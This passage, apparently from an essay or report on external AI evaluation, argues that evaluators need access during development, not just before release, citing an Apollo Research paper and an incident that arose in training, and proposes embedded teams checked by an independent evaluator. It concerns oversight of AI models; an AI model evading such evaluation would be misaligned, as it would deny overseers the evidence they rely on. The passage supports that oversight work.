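When evaluators get access to a model also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluation services and gains if companies accept this argument, but the argument is good, because an outsider who first sees a model the week before its release cannot observe what it did during training.

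Good evidence therefore often requires evaluators to spend months inside a company, which makes them somewhat less independent. One way to reduce this problem is to have an embedded team collect the evidence and a second evaluator, with no staff at the company, check the sealed version.
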